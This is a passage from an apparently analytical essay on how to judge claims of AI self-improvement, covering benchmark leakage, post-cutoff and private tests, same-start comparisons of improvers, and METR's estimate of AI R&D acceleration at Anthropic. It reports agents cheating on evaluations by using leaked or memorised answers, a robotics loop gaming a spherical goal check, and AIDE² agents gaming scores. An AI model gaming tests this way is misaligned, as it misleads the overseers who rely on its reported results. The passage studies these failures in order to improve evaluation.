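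Reviewing logs and code catches violations after the fact, but not all of them. Anthropic's improved detection found three single-agent cases for Opus 4.6 and nine for Sonnet 4.6 that its first version had missed. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may also make errors in both directions. A single miss can matter. AIME has a weight of 0.2265 in PostTrainBench, and an agent with three full sets has 12 AIME runs. If one undetected run rose from 2% to 100% because the model had memorised the answers, the agent's overall score would rise by

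0.2265 × 98 / 12 ≈ 1.8 points

which is more than the 1.6 points between first and second place.

After finding a violation, evaluators have to decide how to score it. Opus 4.6's team score on BrowseComp was 86.81% with the leaked answers and 86.57% after the reruns. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94%, which underestimates the model's ability because it could solve eight of the problems without the leak. The penalty in PostTrainBench has the same effect. It removes the reward for cheating, but the average then mixes an agent's skill at training models with its willingness to follow the rules.

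Publishing both numbers would distinguish the two. Ganhotra argues for a similar norm for coding leaderboards, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each leaderboard would publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For an agent that trains models, the equivalent would be to publish the number of flagged runs, the average score with penalties, and the average score over repeated runs that passed review.

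## Tests the model cannot have seen

A model cannot recall a question written after its training ended, and it is unlikely to have trained on one that the test's owners kept secret. Four test designs rely on this.

| Design | Rules out | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written twin of an old test | recall of the old questions | practice on the same type of question |
| Tasks dated after training ended | copies of the tasks in the training data | older problems that the new ones resemble, and answers looked up during the test |
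| Altered or generated variants | recall of stored answers | a memorised method for a familiar template |
| Private tests | copying from the web | leaks through evaluation, and adaptation to repeated scores |

### A twin for GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K and written by people without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the intended solution, and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K.

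Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have a larger gap (Spearman's *r*² = 0.36), which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But these models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

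These results are now mostly of historical interest. The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which new models could train on it.

### How a harder test imitates a leak

A lower score on a twin is evidence of a leak only if the two tests are equally hard. Suppose the old problems take five steps and the new ones six, and a model gets each step right with a fixed probability. The table shows how three models that have memorised nothing would score. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

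| Accuracy per step | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 |
| 95 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 1.0 |

The weaker models lose several points, while the strongest lose almost none. GSM1k showed a similar contrast between some smaller models and the leading ones, so unequal difficulty is a serious alternative explanation.

Zhang and colleagues used three checks to test whether GSM1k was comparable to GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Results varied by about one problem, so this test could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but they were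 so weak at arithmetic that a harder set could barely have lowered their scores.

Comparing models of similar strength gives better evidence. Several models that did well on GSM8K, including the Claude models, scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others with similar GSM8K scores did clearly worse. If the new problems were simply harder, these models should all have lost about the same amount.

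Equal scores on the two tests do not prove that the training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone. They think it is more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, *m* and *g* in the formula from the first section are nearly equal, and the leak adds almost nothing to the score.

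Someone auditing a self-improvement claim can avoid most of the difficulty problem by giving the same new test to the models from before and after the loop. But a twin test contains the same kind of question as the original, so practice on that kind raises scores on both, as it did on the unseen half of MuSR.

### Tasks newer than the model

Competitions supply new problems every year, so evaluators don't have to commission them. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025. It found that models had made substantial progress on new problems and confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff.

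The date made a large difference in the Qwen experiments described earlier, where most of the benefit of random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025.

Test tasks chosen by publication date need to postdate all training, including fine-tuning and the self-improvement loop. A task published after pretraining may still enter the loop's data, and an agent with web access may find the solution during the test. New tasks can also call for old methods. Many CodeForces problems, for example, have semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. Success on a task published after training is therefore weak evidence that the model's solution is original.

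Such tests also tend to be small. If a model solves half the problems, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points on AIME's 30 problems and about 4 on *MathArena*'s 162. Sampling many answers per problem reduces the noise in the answers, but not the chance that this year's problems happened to suit the model. One year's competition may be harder than the last, so a lower score on the newer one doesn't prove that the older one leaked.

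### Changing the numbers

A program can generate unlimited new questions. The functional evaluations of Srivastava and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, turn each benchmark problem into a function that fills in different numbers every time, and the evaluator uses each version only once. A model therefore cannot succeed by recalling a stored answer. However, this approach covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, and a model that has memorised the method for one template can solve every version of it.

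Changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder without anyone noticing. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If he sends 17-page letters to 13 friends, the answer is 17 × 13 × 2 × 52 = 22,984. The reasoning is the same, but the multiplication is harder. Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers because language models do worse with larger numbers, even on otherwise identical problems.

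An evaluator can draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones and correct for difficulty with a clean reference model, as the Inflation Score does. The reference model should be about as strong as the suspect one, because extra difficulty usually lowers a weak model's score more than a very strong model's. Such a reference model may not exist for the newest agents.

### Private tests and saturation

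Keeping a test private stops others from copying it off the web. But anyone who runs it on a closed model has to send the questions to the company that made the model. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies usually don't train on such material, but they kept a few finished problems entirely to themselves so that a later comparison could reveal a leak. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions like those that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

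Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked whether private tests stay useful for longer. They studied 60 benchmarks and called one saturated when its scores no longer separated the best models. They measured this with

index = *e*^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the top five scores differ by less than the noise in them. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. They found no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones, and rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster.

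Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test items secret protects a benchmark less than people hope. Developers learn what kind of question it contains and can optimise for that without seeing any of its items. Their result also fits the view that leakage is not the main reason scores rise, because if models were really getting better, their scores would bunch near the top on both private and public tests.

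The study gives only weak support to either reading because it has only four private benchmarks. If none of the four had been saturated, that would have been the strongest possible result in favor of keeping benchmarks private. But with 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, it would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values themselves could be more sensitive, but it would also rest on four cases.

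The index also measures how close the top scores are at one moment, not how fast they rose or whether leaked test data inflated them. A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated, because the top scores move apart if one developer trains on the test and the others don't.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on a technical choice. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their method gives a high index of 0.79, while using all 1,000 questions gives a very low one of 0.0006. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

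The choice matters less for comparing private with public tests, since that depends mostly on the order. But it affects how to read the finding that larger tests are less saturated. The index includes the number of questions, so some of that relationship follows from the formula. The share of saturated benchmarks rose with age, from 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% for those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

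GSM1k gives more direct evidence about the two readings because it is a private version of a public test, GSM8K. The leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both, so memorised questions cannot explain their high GSM8K scores, though practice on similar problems still could.

### Problems with no known answer

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could have leaked into a model's training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

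Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem that September. The problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI also wrote out its results fully in Lean.

The usual explanations for a false gain don't apply when a model solves an open problem and a checker verifies the proof. The model could not have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and the checker would reject a persuasive but wrong argument. Luck can help a system find a proof but doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. A single success shows that the system can solve such a problem, but not how often it would. If a company tries a thousand open problems and announces the one it solves, the result is like a pass@k score with an unknown *k*.

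Checking a proof also doesn't show whose ideas it contains. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until late in the work, according to remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the Navier-Stokes case, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related progress with Alpöge hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Computational Complexity, that work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

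### Paid work as a test

Famous proofs are rare and hard to compare over time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

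Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its table notes an effort setting ("high") only for Fable 5.2, so part of the lead might come from different settings. With 230 scored projects, the standard error of the 41.3% score is about 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise since 2025.

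The index publishes only 10 of its projects and computes its scores from the other 230. None of the project descriptions turn up in a web search. Some of the professionals' finished work is online, but not in a form that an agent could download and submit whole, and Mazeika and colleagues block those sites. They took at most 33 projects from work they had found online. Even if an agent had copied all 33 and passed, that would explain only about 14 of the 41 points.

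Other leaks remain possible. A company's servers receive the briefs whenever someone tests its model, and the company could then commission similar projects for training. But most projects have no single correct result to memorise, and a model that learned to do acceptable freelance work from such practice would have learned what the index is meant to measure. People grade the work, so the model can't benefit from sharing a weakness with an AI judge. Human graders can still make mistakes, although two evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time.

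The proofs and the freelance scores are strong evidence of ability, but they don't show that a system improved itself. The 2.5% and 41.3% scores come from different agents, and in the 13 months between them people supplied new data, chips and training methods. Neither score measures how much AI contributed to that work.

### An enzyme system with a disputed history

Leakage is also an issue for discoveries, because unpublished work can reach a model before the public sees it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced on September 23, 2026 that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed the search to 3,500 possible systems, and wrote reports on the final 20.

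One of these systems, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, laid out somewhat like part of the gene-editing system CRISPR. Its function is unknown.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist on the team, first came across the enzymes in 2022. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which quotes the Times, Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year and worried that its information "was used to train future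 versions of the models".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing ART. As evidence of how the discovery happened, its researchers Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA sequences and noticing the unusual repeats. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated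 DNA.

The transcripts make simple recall less likely, but something in training could still have made this candidate look more interesting than thousands of others. The match with Mestre's work is weak evidence of a leak, because the Copenhagen team had found the repeats without Anthropic's search, and another careful search could find them too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many in the field knew of these systems.

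The doubts about human direction have more support in Anthropic's own documents. As Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Recul cites a comment by the biologist Ilya Finkelstein that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The claim that Claude worked autonomously is therefore stronger for spotting the pattern than for working out what it was.

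Anthropic could test for a leak by repeating the first phase with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team began sharing its work. If that model also picked out ART, a leak would not be necessary to explain the discovery. The result would show that Claude could find the pattern independently, even if the Copenhagen team found it first.

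## Whether the improvement process itself got better

A self-improvement loop can produce a system with real new ability without getting better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims developers make about such loops, and each needs its own evidence. In the table, "improver" means the part of the system that proposes changes.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
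|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system is better than the first | a higher score on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal resources | a higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation: gains build up over rounds | audited scores from several rounds on the same tasks | an audit only at the end |
| Repeatability: the loop brings gains when run again | two or more audited runs of the whole loop | repeated tests of one final system |
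| Better improver | an earlier and a later improver applied to the same system with the same budget | a better final system, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
| Compounding: the improver's gains grow | a series of such comparisons, with total costs | a few rounds of accelerating scores |

These claims don't build on one another in order. A loop may end with a better system in every run even though some rounds make it worse. A loop whose improver never changes can also satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems, including AIDE², work this way. In the main run that Srikanth and colleagues report, the rewriting agent stayed the same, and only the research agent it rewrote changed.

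A count of accepted changes supports none of the five claims. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics loop that tested every new skill before keeping it, using replays, a task set aside for the purpose, and paired trials in scenes that were new to the robot. In 123 rounds, the robot never succeeded at the target task. The goal check used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface. People also repaired the surrounding code about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

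Real gains may not last or recur either. Another loop, DataFoundry, performed best after two rounds, and a third cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. In tests of MedForge-RSI with configurations fixed in advance, the best result from a single run often failed to recur with other random seeds.

### Why one run cannot isolate the improver

In an ordinary run, the improver and the system it works on change together. Chen and colleagues use a small example to show why this matters. A system scores zero in both state A and state B, but any improver, old or new, raises the score by 0.1 from A and by 0.8 from B.

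| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

If the run applies the earlier improver in state A and the later one in state B, it records only those two gains. The later improver looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good, because B was easier to improve from the same starting score.

More generally, let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the average audited gain when improver *I* works on system *s*. The change in gain from one round to the next is

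*g*(*s*₂, *I*₂) − *g*(*s*₁, *I*₁) = [*g*(*s*₂, *I*₂) − *g*(*s*₂, *I*₁)] + [*g*(*s*₂, *I*₁) − *g*(*s*₁, *I*₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new improver, and the second is the effect of the new starting point. Separating them requires *g*(*s*₂, *I*₁), the gain that the earlier improver would have made on the later system, which an ordinary run never measures. Repeating the run can help, but only if chance can give two runs different improvers in the same state.

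A run can also hide a real improvement in the improver. Suppose the earlier improver removes 40% of a system's remaining errors and the later one removes 50%. If the system starts at 50%, the first round raises its score to 70%, a gain of 20 points. The second raises it to 85%, a gain of only 15 points, even though the later improver is better.

Researchers can use a same-start comparison to measure whether the improver itself got better. They give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then audit both results. In the example with two states, both improvers would gain 0.1 from A, and the false advantage would disappear. In the example with errors, starting both from 50% would produce gains of 20 and 25 points, a real difference of 5 points.

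The copies must be identical except for the improver. Chen and colleagues rejected a comparison from a system called SwarmRSI because the later improver came with research material that contained parts of solutions. They rejected one from Hyperagents because the agent that solves tasks had changed along with the agent that improves it.

Many teams run the whole self-improvement loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports this comparison. Such a test shows whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a run. But the two runs soon work on different systems, so the result doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one if both started from the same system.

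### How often studies report the evidence

To find out how common such evidence is, Chen and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 records up to October 17, 2026, including 106 that had appeared since the start of September. After they removed surveys, theory papers and other records without a tested loop, 114 studies remained. The table covers the 90 studies in which the researchers called their own system recursive self-improvement.

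| Claim | Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Product | a test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation | audits of several rounds | 27 of the 45 that made the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability | audits of two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | a same-start comparison with a matched budget | 4 of the 26 that made the claim (15%) |

In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers reported a single run or did not say how many they did. Repeated runs are probably rare largely because they are expensive, as one run may involve training models or many attempts by agents.

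The shortage of same-start comparisons has more to do with study design. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 included a comparison relevant to that claim. Of these, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine compared something else, such as a different method, and three started from the same system but did not state that budgets were equal. The proposed method won in 22 of the 23, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers whose comparison fails are less likely to claim a better improver.

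The shares are uncertain because an AI assistant did most of the coding. To check its work, a person coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and a third reader sided with the person on 174 of them. Chen and colleagues corrected the codes for the sample, clarified their rules and had the affected items coded again, but nobody checked most of the other studies individually.

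Of the 22 studies in the corrected sample that called their own system recursive self-improvement, ten (45%) tested on tasks unused for selection and three (14%) audited repeated runs. The totals in the table include these 22, so the shares among the other 68 studies must be about 65% and 25%. The assistant was probably too generous, especially about whether a test was independent of selection. With only 22 studies, the 95% interval for the 45% runs from about 27% to 65%.

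The assistant also seems to have overlooked exaggerated framing. In the full census, 30% of the 90 studies claimed a broader scope than they had tested, compared with 55% in the corrected sample. The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because an independent human coder assessed every study that claimed to have made the improver better.

All these figures describe what researchers report, so a missing test does not mean that a system failed it. The search also misses similar work under other names, so Chen and colleagues examined 20 established works, only two of which their search had found. Five of the 20 repeated their runs. Eight claimed that the improvement process itself got better, but only one of those included a comparison from identical starting material.

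Testing practice may be improving. Of the studies posted since September 2026, 66% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, compared with 46% of earlier studies. With so few studies, chance could explain the difference.

### Controls for resources and for luck

A self-improvement loop often uses a lot of computation, and a simpler method might do just as well with the same amount. A budget-matched baseline tests this by using the same resources without the loop's method. It might sample many answers from the starting system and keep the best, or run a fixed improver for the same number of proposals.

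If a loop raises a score from 40% to 52%, but the starting system reaches 49% when it spends the same budget on extra search, only 3 of the 12 points gained are an advantage of the loop over plain search. Chen and colleagues found that 87% of the 90 studies compared their loop with some baseline, but only 37% matched the budget.

Claims that the product improved should be tested by giving both systems equal resources per task, including the same number of attempts, while claims that the loop improved require equal search or training budgets. Matching the number of proposals isn't enough if one improver uses far more tokens per proposal. Whether a loop is worth running depends on all the resources it uses, including those used for failed candidates and human repairs.

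A null control tests for gains due to luck. Researchers run the same loop but remove the useful information, for example by shuffling the feedback or accepting changes at random. Any remaining gain comes from selection and other side effects. A null control doesn't rely on the assumption of independent errors used in the earlier calculation for a loop that tries useless changes, because it measures the false gain in the actual loop.

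Shao and colleagues' random rewards were a control of this kind, and they produced a 21.4-point gain, so the result of a null control can be far from zero. Only 17 of the 90 studies (19%) reported a null control. The true share may be higher, since the estimate from the corrected sample, which also includes studies that did not call their own system recursive self-improvement, was 28%.

The controls a study needs depend on its claim. A test on fresh tasks can establish without a null control that a finished system is better. Null controls matter mainly when a loop scores many candidates. Stronger claims need several kinds of evidence together, but only 6 of the 90 studies combined a budget-matched comparator with audits of several rounds and of repeated runs.

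### What same-start comparisons found

MetaRSI provides the clearest positive result. Its developers made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver. With the same budget and sealed test data, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is direct evidence that the updated improver was better, though it comes from one starting system. It doesn't show that a further update would bring another advantage.

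STOP starts with a program that asks a language model to improve other programs, then applies this program to its own code. STOP's developers tested the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, with the same initial solutions. The self-improved version did better than the original when run with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The other two matched comparisons among the 26 studies also favoured the later improver. In Sivia, a learned updater beat the initial one when both revised the same skill. In MASS, a trained model was better than its predecessor at designing workflows. But MASS uses one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and its scores rose with model judges while staying flat on two benchmarks that run tests. Its graders may share a bias of the kind found in Zhou's experiments.

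For AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent that the loop had discovered would also be better at making improvements. They ran the loop three times with this agent writing the rewrites and three times with the agent developed by people, all from the same start. The final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The loop accepted some of the discovered agent's rewrites, but the researchers call the comparison indecisive because noise adds up across the loop's two levels and further runs were too expensive.

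Such a small difference doesn't prove the two improvers are equally good. The entire main run of AIDE² raised the grade by only 0.075, and three runs of the same loop had accepted seven, two and four rewrites. With that much variation, three runs per improver could easily miss a useful advantage.

The claim that AIDE² produced a better agent has much stronger support. The final agent improved on outside benchmarks. It also gamed its scores less often on a separate set of programming tasks, with the rate falling from 55% to 32%, although the loop had not selected for this. However, the agent had no measurable advantage at improving other agents, even though it was better at research tasks.

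Supporting a claim that improvement compounds would require a series of these comparisons. Two of the studies that did not state equal budgets came close by applying improvers from several rounds to the same starting system, and the later improvers did better. With equal budgets, such a series could show whether the advantage grows.

### The same questions at Anthropic

At an AI company, the whole research organisation does the improving, including the AI that its staff use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined how much AI has sped up this process at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees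 and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values between 1.1 and 2.9.

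Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Any such index rises faster if a developer tunes its newer models to benchmarks more heavily than its older ones, even if real progress stays steady.

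Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still describe the recent jump as a single step. The internal models make the acceleration clearer, but outsiders can't test them.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

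The rising index supports the product claim and the accumulation claim, subject to the usual doubts about benchmarks. It can't show repeatability, because it covers one history of one company. It also doesn't establish on its own that the improver got better, because the 2026 research process works on 2026 models, which may have been easier to improve, as in the example with two states.

METR tried to narrow this gap by considering other causes of the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The team guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. This is some evidence that the improvement process got better, though weaker than a comparison from the same starting point. *AI is dramatically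 accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

A company could run a small comparison by giving two similar teams the same starting model, chips and deadline, and letting one team use last year's Claude and the other this year's. RSI Bench already does something similar for AI agents working without humans, since every model starts from the same working baselines. But neither test would cover a whole company's research process.

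### How much better the improver would have to be

Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. The reasoning can be written as a short calculation. Let *a* be the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms, with training compute responsible for the rest. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to run *x* times as fast, where

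(1 − *a*) + *a*·*x* = 2, so *x* = 1 + 1/*a*

If *a* is between one half and two thirds, *x* is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra suggests the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so the work has to speed up by *x*², or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

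The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't confirm this, and people may misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration during that time, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The lack of a known obstacle is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't a series of measurements showing that the improvement process produces growing gains.

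### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, reaching it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The interval for METR's own later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*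 (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

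Counting expected progress makes sense in a safety policy, because a company that waits for firm proof may act too late. The filing is less useful as evidence. The overall rate of progress supports the accumulation claim, but the statement about future models is a forecast that the improver will get better, which is not evidence for any of the five claims.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If algorithms account for 80% of progress, the formula above gives an *x* of 2.25. Researchers' work would then have to speed up about fivefold, near the low end of Cotra's range, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

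Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which has fallen over time. The later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve test problems doesn't affect this loss. But leaks can lower it, as in the MATH experiments, so the text used to measure it has to stay out of the training data.

Falling loss over successive models supports the product and accumulation claims for pretraining. Better algorithms explain how the models improved, but people may have found most of those algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so more compute for experiments could have sped up discoveries even if the improver had stayed the same.
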